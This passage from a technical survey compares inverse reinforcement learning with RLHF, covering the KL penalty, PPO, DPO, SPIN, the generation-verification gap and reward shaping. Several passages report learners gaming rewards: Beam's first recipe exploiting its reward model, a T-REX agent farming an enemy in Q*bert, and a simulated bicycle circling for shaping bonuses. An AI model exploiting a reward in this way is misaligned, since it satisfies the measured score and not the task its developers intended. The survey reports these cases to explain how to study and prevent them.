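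The reward model learned from comparisons of particular models' outputs, so its scores may be badly wrong for text unlike those outputs. Without the penalty, PPO can find degenerate text that scores well.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the policy that maximises this objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

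where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy is a perfect clone of the courier, with a 70/20/10 split, and the reward model has learned the rewards above. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy splits trips 91/7/2. With $\beta = 10$ it stays close to the clone, at 73/18/9, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it takes A more than 97 per cent of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL would train a policy on the same rewards to reproduce the 70/20/10 split. RLHF goes past it because the reference policy already favours A and the reward favours A again.

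PPO needs a reward for every token, but the reward model gives one score for the whole response. In the usual arrangement, as Lambert explains, each token gets a reward of $-\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and the last token also gets the reward model's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token that has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference gets −0.07. If its probability under the policy were 0.15, it would get +0.07. Over many responses, these per-token terms average out to the KL penalty. Generalised advantage estimation then spreads the final score back over the earlier tokens.

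Four networks are in memory during this stage:

- The policy writes the responses, and PPO updates it.
- The value network predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. It also learns during training. Ouyang and colleagues initialised it from the reward model.
- The reward model scores finished responses and stays fixed.
- The reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty and also stays fixed.

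The KL penalty is needed as well as PPO's clipping because it limits the policy's total drift over hundreds of rounds.

### Backflips and video games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) made RLHF practical for deep networks. The researchers wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare them. The researchers fitted the reward to these judgements with the Bradley-Terry model. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious.

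The learner never saw the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task let it nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, it learned substantially in most games from 5,500 comparisons, but the results were more uneven. With human feedback, it never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm that had the true score, because people gave credit for progress towards overtaking even though that progress did not add to the score. These human-feedback results come from one run per task.

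The best-known result is a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with about 5,000 labels cost $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing, so cheaper labels would not have saved much more.

These experiments used TRPO for the robots and A2C, another policy-gradient method, for the games, rather than PPO. Throughout training, people compared new clips from the current policy, and the researchers updated the reward model with those comparisons. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, performance was poor. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

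### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained to predict internet text, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and judged the data. The SFT set had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, the reward-model set had 33,000 prompts with rankings, and PPO used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. For each ranking, a labeller ordered four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass over them, so they processed all pairs from a prompt together.

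Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The SFT model is a better baseline for measuring what comparisons and PPO add to demonstrations, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to it 73.4 per cent of the time. Part of that margin comes from the large amount of extra human data used to train InstructGPT.

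The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models could be unstable in training. In a test with separate groups of labellers, reward models predicted the choices of people in their training group 72.4 per cent of the time and those of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. Two labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller did.

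PPO also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing in next-word training on the pretraining data.

### The optimisers in use now

In practice, GRPO and its variants have largely replaced PPO for RLHF, though surveys such as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describe PPO as the canonical algorithm. RLOO also works without a value network. It subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's score, so scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of 0.53, 0, 0 and −0.53. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so doubling the scores doubles the advantages.

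PPO's conservative updates may also be unnecessary for fine-tuning language models. Zeng and colleagues report the argument that policy gradients are less noisy there than in the tasks PPO was designed for. However, *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) compares PPO with GRPO on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The KL divergence from the reference policy levelled off at about 0.43 with PPO, but with GRPO it kept growing and averaged 0.78 late in training. One small model is limited evidence, but the difference matters if the reward model is unreliable far from the reference policy.

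For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer now often replaces the reward model. Lambert notes that engineers then often reduce or drop the KL penalty because there is less for the policy to exploit. Preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks where no program can check the response, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses them for such tasks.

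A recent example is Beam, a language model described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its developers trained it using GRPO with a reward model that generates text. The reward model compares the policy's response with a fixed "anchor" response and outputs which is better. This worked better than scoring responses one at a time, which squeezed the scores for each prompt into about a quarter of the available range. The developers also subtracted a length penalty because the reward model favoured long answers. Their first recipe collapsed when the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The final model beat a competitor, GLM 5.2, in 56.3 per cent of human comparisons, almost exactly the rate their automatic evaluation had predicted.

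### The two procedures side by side

| | IRL with PPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Recorded behaviour, without grades | Choices between outputs, usually after some demonstrations for the SFT step |
| What the learner assumes about them | The demonstrator picks among all possible trajectories, and better ones are exponentially more likely | The judge picks between the outputs shown, and the better one is more likely to win |
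| Do the policy's samples enter the reward update? | Yes, in every round, as behaviour to score lower | Only if a person has compared them |
| Is the reward fixed before policy training? | No, the two alternate | Usually, though Christiano and colleagues alternated |
| What PPO is for | Training the policy and supplying samples for the reward gradient | Training the policy |
| What keeps the policy in check | The next reward update, and an entropy term | The KL penalty |
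| Main human cost | Skilled demonstrations, unless logs already exist | Many quick judgements |
| Main computing cost | Policy training while the reward keeps changing | One round of policy training, with up to four networks in memory |

The difference in the reward update matters most in practice. Zeng and colleagues describe an IRL update for language models as a comparison in which the demonstration is always preferred to the policy's own response. Suppose the policy samples route A and the demonstration drawn from the log is one of the courier's rare trips on C. The update raises C's reward and lowers A's, although A is the better route. These updates cancel out on average once the policy chooses each route as often as the courier does, so the policy has to be updated as the reward changes. In RLHF, a dispatcher who sees the same two trips will probably choose A, and that judgement stays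 valid however the policy changes later.

This makes PPO easier to replace in RLHF. If PPO fails, engineers can keep the reward model and try another optimiser. They can also skip reinforcement learning and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. In IRL, a policy that fails to learn also spoils the reward, because the reward is trained on the policy's samples.

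When an IRL policy finds behaviour that scores too highly, the behaviour appears in the next batch of samples and the reward update lowers its score. In RLHF the reward is fixed, so somebody has to notice the problem and collect new comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues say the comparison and PPO steps can be repeated with the latest policy, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

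Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations for language models are typically more expensive than preferences. That is plausible, since writing a good answer takes longer than choosing one, and the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed only three to five seconds per comparison. But demonstrations are cheaper when they are a by-product of something people do anyway. For example, a delivery company already has its couriers' routes but would have to pay dispatchers to compare them.

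### Surpassing the demonstrator

A common argument for comparisons is that they let a learner do better than the people it learns from. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, which limits the learner to the demonstrator's level. Their method, T-REX, starts with poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a reward network on pairs of short excerpts, using the Bradley-Terry loss so that excerpts from higher-ranked demonstrations score higher. PPO then trains a policy on this fixed reward. T-REX therefore applies the RLHF procedure to the kind of data IRL uses, with a ranking added.

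The hope is that the learned reward captures what improves along the ranking and that the trend continues beyond the best demonstration. On eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations each from partly trained policies, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven. In Breakout the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221, while GAIL scored 0.28 despite training only on demonstrations from the best of these policies. (Each score is the best of three training runs.) These rankings came from the true game scores, which would not be available in practice. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations by watching videos, 63 to 88 per cent of their pairwise judgements were right, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

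Some of these wins are weak evidence that the learned reward was accurate. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against 800 for the best demonstration because PPO had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, but the learned reward was a poor predictor of the true scores of better play. The trend can also be misleading. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Pong, it still beat the best demonstration, but it learned a reward that was higher for long games than for winning ones.

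*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) runs a cleaner test on 100 small random grid worlds, giving two methods the same demonstrations but only one of them the ranking. With 20 suboptimal demonstrations, the policy from a Bayesian form of IRL fell short of the best possible return by 3.08 on average, compared with 0.006 for the method that used the ranking. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 2 to 30 barely helped the IRL method, which shows that the ranking carries information that more demonstrations of the same quality don't. A version of the IRL method that was given labels for good and bad demonstrations did better, but it still fell short by at least 0.84.

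IRL can still surpass its demonstrator. The courier drives 4.4 kilometres on average, and maximum-entropy IRL infers a reward of −1.06 per kilometre from that average alone. A policy trained to match the courier will also average 4.4 kilometres. But a policy that maximises the inferred reward without the entropy term always takes the 4-kilometre route, and would take a new 3-kilometre road if one opened. In Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's helicopter simulation, the best controller for the inferred reward likewise flew better than the noisy demonstrations.

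This works because the courier's mistakes are rarer than the good choices. Suppose instead that the courier doesn't know the short cuts and takes A 10 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 70 per cent. The average trip is now 5.6 kilometres, so IRL infers a reward of +1.06 per kilometre, and optimising that reward harder makes the policy worse. A dispatcher who ranks the three trips correctly would still give the learner a reward that favours short routes. Comparisons help most when the demonstrator is usually wrong, which is the situation T-REX was built for. IRL may be enough for a demonstrator who is usually right but inconsistent.

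Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, make the condition more exact. Suppose the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} \;>\; \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

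where $J^*$ is the best possible return, $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrator's, and $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learner's policy and the optimal one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last term is 2, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The demonstrator must leave at least that much room for improvement. The condition applies however the learner obtained the reward, so an accurate reward from IRL would do as well as one from rankings.

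The ranking doesn't have to come from people either. In the same paper, Brown and colleagues clone the demonstrator, add increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assume that noisier behaviour is worse. They then train a reward on this automatic ranking and run PPO. The method, D-REX, beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. Besides the demonstrations, it relies on the assumption that noise makes behaviour worse, which holds only if the clone is clearly better than random. GAIL also beat the best demonstration on one of these tasks, Hopper, scoring 2,700 against 1,168. Part of that may come from GAIL's positive reward, which gives the agent a bonus for staying upright.

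The most direct evidence for language models comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). It also beat much larger models that had learned only by imitation. Reddit users wrote the reference summaries for their own posts, so these were probably not very hard to beat.

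## When the two methods give the same answer

Comparisons helped in these experiments because they contained information that the demonstrations lacked. But if the courier's trips and the dispatcher's choices reflect the same preferences, IRL and RLHF infer the same reward. Under some further assumptions, fitting a policy directly to the data, without a separate reward model, also gives the same final policy.

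### One formula for trips and comparisons

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of data as noisy choices. A person picks option $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\kappa\, r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\kappa\, r(c')\big)}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At $\kappa = 0$ the choice is random, and at a very large $\kappa$ the person always picks the best option. For a demonstration, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken, and the formula is the maximum-entropy model. For a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the two outputs on the screen, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Because both are likelihoods over the same reward, a learner can multiply them and fit one reward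 function to a mixed dataset.

Suppose the courier and the dispatcher share the rewards from the three-route example and both have $\kappa = 1$. Then the difference in reward between any two routes equals the logarithm of the odds of one over the other in either dataset.

| Pair | Courier's trips | Dispatcher's choices | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 to 20 | 77.8 to 22.2 | 1.25 |
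| A and C | 70 to 10 | 87.5 to 12.5 | 1.95 |
| B and C | 20 to 10 | 66.7 to 33.3 | 0.69 |

The datasets give the same answer because, in this formula, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If the city closed route C, the courier would still take A 3.5 times as often as B.

A single demonstration usually carries more information than a single comparison. In a task with four actions and twenty steps, a demonstration picks out one of about a trillion action sequences, which is up to 40 bits, while a comparison gives at most one bit. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a goal and should keep off a rug. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal reveals nothing about the goal's value, whereas a demonstration gives some information about it. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, a learner that could choose which kind of data to request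 did best when it asked for demonstrations early on and comparisons later, to fine-tune what it had learned. The standard RLHF pipeline uses the same order, starting with SFT on demonstrations.

### What breaks the agreement

People may differ in how consistent they are. If the dispatcher picks A over B 95 times in 100, the dispatcher's $\kappa$ is 2.35 times the courier's. The same $\kappa$ predicts that A will beat C 99 times in 100. If it does, the two datasets still support the same reward, provided the learner fits a separate $\kappa$ to each, which Jeon and colleagues' formula allows. If A beats C only 90 times in 100, no value of $\kappa$ makes the two datasets fit the same reward.

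The two people may also want different things. A courier who avoids route B because of its stairs and a dispatcher who cares about fuel have different reward functions. A reward fitted to both datasets is a compromise that may match neither person's reward function.

The hardest case is an option that nobody demonstrated or compared. Suppose a new road opens and the courier hasn't heard of it. If engineers include the road in the courier's set of options, IRL treats every trip on another route as evidence against the new road. Comparisons that don't include the road provide no evidence about it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can easily get the demonstrator's options wrong because it never observes them, and Zeng and colleagues list the demonstration model's need for complete knowledge of the options as a limitation. A neural network will still give the new road a score, based on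 how it generalises from other roads.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the exact solution of RLHF's objective in a few steps. For one prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

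The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term lowers the total unless the policy equals $\pi^*$, where it is zero, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

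With the courier's clone as the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, $\pi^*$ is the 91/7/2 split from earlier and scores 0.81 on the objective. The clone scores 0.62, and the 0.19 difference is its divergence from $\pi^*$. If the reference policy instead takes each route equally often, $\pi^*$ is 70/20/10, which is the maximum-entropy distribution. The policy step in maximum-entropy IRL is therefore a special case of the RLHF policy step in which the reference policy is uniform.

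For a language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. PPO avoids the sum by sampling responses and moving the policy towards $\pi^*$ a little at a time.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum in another way, by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

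This means that every policy is optimal for some reward, which we can read off from the policy's own probabilities except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels. The rest, written for the policy in training, is its implicit reward, $u_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Substituting it into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

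$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u_\phi(x,y_w) - u_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training is then ordinary supervised learning on the comparisons. It needs the policy and the reference policy, but no separate reward model, value network or sampling. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. Updates are larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

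Starting from the courier's clone, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF. If DPO fits the dispatcher's comparisons perfectly with $\beta = 1$, the policy splits trips 91/7/2. The implicit reward is $\ln(0.907/0.7) = 0.26$ for A and $\ln(0.074/0.2) = -0.99$ for B. The difference is 1.25, as in the table.

DPO also loses no generality in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function has exactly one equivalent of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, so they predict the same comparisons and lead to the same best policy.

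"Direct Preference Optimization" first compared DPO with PPO on continuing film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since both methods optimise the same objective, PPO must have been optimising it badly. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference in about 61 per cent of cases, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

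Later studies mostly favour online methods, which train on fresh samples from the policy. The original DPO is offline because it uses a fixed set of preference comparisons. *Humanline* (2025) summarises recent work as finding that online training can reach better performance but needs more computation and is less stable. It also reports that online DPO closes most, but not all, of the gap with PPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), online DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by 56.6 per cent relative to offline DPO. Online DPO also did marginally better than GRPO in one comparison, which suggests that fresh samples matter more than the choice of optimiser.

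### When the reward model changes nothing

This is puzzling, because in theory the detour through a reward model shouldn't help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and direct fitting give the same policy if training always finds the exact optimum and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. A policy represents a reward function by scoring each response with its log-probability. In the simplest version, which has an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy, the proof goes as follows:

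1. Fit a reward model $\hat r$ by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Fit a policy $\hat\pi$ directly by minimising the same loss, with $\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$ as the score. Both searches minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$.
3. Train a policy on $\hat r$ with the entropy bonus. The best one is proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.

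The same argument shows that RLHF and DPO with a reference policy agree if the policy network can represent the best possible policy. Neither result depends on the number of comparisons or which responses they cover. The proofs assume that the transitions are known, which holds for plain text. A robot, however, learns about its surroundings by acting, so its samples can contain information that the original data lack.

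For text, sampling adds no information about what people want. The reward model's scores come from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and passing data through an intermediate model can lose information but can't add any. This argument doesn't apply to Christiano and colleagues' experiments, where people kept judging new clips from the current policy.

### The same result for demonstrations

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) use a DPO-style loss without human comparisons. Their method, SPIN, has a fine-tuned model answer the prompts from the demonstrations it was fine-tuned on. It then trains the model to prefer the demonstrated responses to its own, using the previous version as the reference policy, and repeats the process with the new version. This is close to the GAIL loop, except that one network serves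 as both discriminator and policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified SPIN has the same expected update as SFT. In their variant, the loss is linear in the difference between the two scores, and the model's responses always come from its current version. The update then raises the log-probability of the demonstrated response, as SFT does, and lowers that of the model's own response. On average, the second part vanishes:

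$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\phi\, \pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \nabla_\phi 1 = 0$$

Maximum-entropy IRL reduces to behavioural cloning when the reward is the log-probability of a policy. The maximum-entropy gradient includes a term that lowers the reward of every response in proportion to how often the policy produces it. When the reward is a log-probability, this term is zero, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the partition function is therefore always 1. The remaining term raises the log-probability of the demonstrated responses, as behavioural cloning does.

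SPIN differs from this variant in both respects. Chen and colleagues use a logistic loss because a linear one has no lower limit, so training could push the score of the model's own responses towards minus infinity. They also generate the responses once per iteration and train on them for two epochs. Only the first gradient step of each iteration matches SFT in expectation, apart from its size, because all the scores are zero at that point and every pair gets the same weight.

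The divergence seems to help. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while further epochs of SFT gained less than one per cent. After its second iteration, SPIN also beat a version of the model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human-annotated, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the model was learning to imitate a stronger one. SPIN's objective reaches its optimum when the policy matches the demonstrations, so the quality of the demonstrations limits it, as it does other imitation methods.

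### Why the detour can still help

To find out where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. They used the DPO loss for both the online and the offline method, so any difference in results could not come from the optimiser. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO.

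With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data. The online version sampled only once, before training, so the experiment tests the combination of a learned reward and samples from the policy, not PPO itself.

Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or plausible explanations and found each one inadequate or incomplete:

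- **Samples from the policy are valuable in themselves.** The scores on these samples come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they contain no new human judgements.
- **Offline DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference.** This probably contributes, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, and both versions in the experiment had the same form of regularisation.
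- **Extra samples make the optimisation easier, even if they are redundant.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online round barely changed the win rate.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The researchers built a narrower dataset, using only summaries from the SFT model and GPT-4o's labels. An online round still improved the offline DPO policy.
- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** They did, but they were also better on familiar ones, so the explanation leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ at all.

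### Generating and checking

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, which they call the generation-verification gap. In Abbeel and Ng's grid world, for example, the reward used to check behaviour was much simpler than a policy that produces it. Ng and Russell made essentially the same argument for IRL over behavioural cloning.

The explanation also depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. A reward model trained on limited data will then learn a simple reward, and reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy for it. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. In principle, DPO could search the same restricted set, but nobody knows how to impose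 the restriction without first learning a reward and then optimising it.

This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, since every policy still corresponds to a reward. But converting a reward to a policy is much harder than the reverse, because it means solving a reinforcement learning problem, while converting a policy to a reward only takes a logarithm. The score DPO gives a token must include the value of everything that could follow it, so learning these scores is as hard as learning the policy.

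The evidence is suggestive. A reward model much smaller than the policy ranked summaries about as well as one of the same size, as we would expect if judging a summary is a simple task. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the online advantage would disappear on tasks where checking is no easier than generating, and they tested this prediction. When the task was to write two-word summaries, the online round improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It brought no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary. Checking is no easier than generating in this case, because a checker has to know the reference summary, and a generator that knew it could copy it.

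Both predictions could have failed, so their success supports the explanation, but both results have other possible causes. Two-word summaries leave little room for one policy to be better than another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new posts, so it may have been inaccurate. An inaccurate reward model would remove the online advantage under almost any theory. The result on the narrower dataset also doesn't quite fit the explanation. When the online round started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO, although judging summaries was presumably still easier than writing them. The explanation also implies that the gap should close with unlimited data, but the gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes the researchers tried.

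### Objections

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one step in this argument. They agree that the reward implicit in a DPO-style policy often ranks responses less accurately than a separate reward model does, but they prove that the need to learn to generate good responses can't be the reason. A policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while making correct responses more likely by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\beta$ is 3, a policy that ranks perfectly may still produce one only once in about 50 million attempts.

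An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These cycles are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained on comparisons told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy on new graphs, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0 per cent, but the policy never generated a valid cycle.

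Razin and colleagues instead blame sensitivity to wording. Updating a DPO-style policy changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one response can lower the score of a paraphrase. In a small controlled test, the implicit reward ranked the original responses perfectly but only about 2 per cent of paraphrased pairs correctly, while a separate reward model ranked them all correctly. With real data, the separate model again did better on paraphrases and translations, but the implicit one was as good or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics.

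This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why reward models are more accurate. It weakens their explanation of why online training produces better policies less, since Razin and colleagues did not test that. The Hamiltonian experiment shows that the two questions are separate, because a policy can fit the comparisons almost perfectly and still be useless at the task. Online training would not necessarily fix such a policy, because if it never samples a valid cycle, there is no good output to reinforce.

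*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) drops the assumption that the reward model and the policy can both represent the right answer. It finds that whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on which of these networks cannot. It also finds that the two methods differ in how efficiently they use limited data, which is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' view. The experiments again used small models.

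The generation-verification gap also varies between tasks. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one earlier study that found no gap when a language model answered factual questions, and another that found cases where models generate better than they verify. Its own experiments with invented facts found a clear gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the benefit of learning a reward first should vary in the same way, even for a single model.

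## Which reward the data can identify

In the three-route example, the courier's trips determine the rewards up to a constant, which does not affect the choice of route. In tasks with several steps, even unlimited demonstrations are consistent with a much wider range of rewards. This ambiguity is harmless while the policy stays in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but it can make the policy fail when the environment changes. Handling such changes is one of the main reasons for learning a reward.

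### One free number for every state

Suppose a courier travels through a town with 1,000 junctions, each with three exits. Specifying a reward for every exit takes 3,000 numbers. Unlimited demonstrations reveal how often the courier takes each exit, but the three probabilities at a junction add up to 1, so the demonstrations supply only 2,000 independent numbers and leave one number per junction undetermined.

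Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that these free numbers are the values of the states. Take a maximum-entropy demonstrator with policy $\pi$, and pick any value $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both that policy and those values:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

The courier may like an exit because it is pleasant in itself or because it leads somewhere good, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is just $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the courier gains nothing by planning ahead. AIRL's $f$ also converges to this reward when $f$ has no special structure.

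More data doesn't remove this freedom. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses least squares to pick one reward from the family and proves how accurately a finite set of demonstrations can recover it. The guarantee applies only to that reward, which may not be the demonstrator's own.

### The shaping theorem

Any two rewards in this family differ, on average over next states, by a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is some function of the state. Adding such a term is called potential-based shaping, and engineers also do it deliberately to give a learner hints. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the hints cancel along a trajectory:

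$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

With discounting, the first term on the right approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer. Every trajectory from $s_0$ therefore gains the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Without discounting, the same holds for tasks that end, provided $\Phi$ is zero in the final state.

Other kinds of hints can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that receives a reward of −1 for each step and 100 at the goal. If an engineer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward yields 2 and a step back yields −1, so riding back and forth forever yields more total reward than reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment, where the simulated bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius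 of 20 to 50 metres. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal also subtracts 3 for each step back, so circling no longer increases the total reward.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from shaping and multiplying every reward by the same positive number, any change to the reward can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

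### A closed bridge

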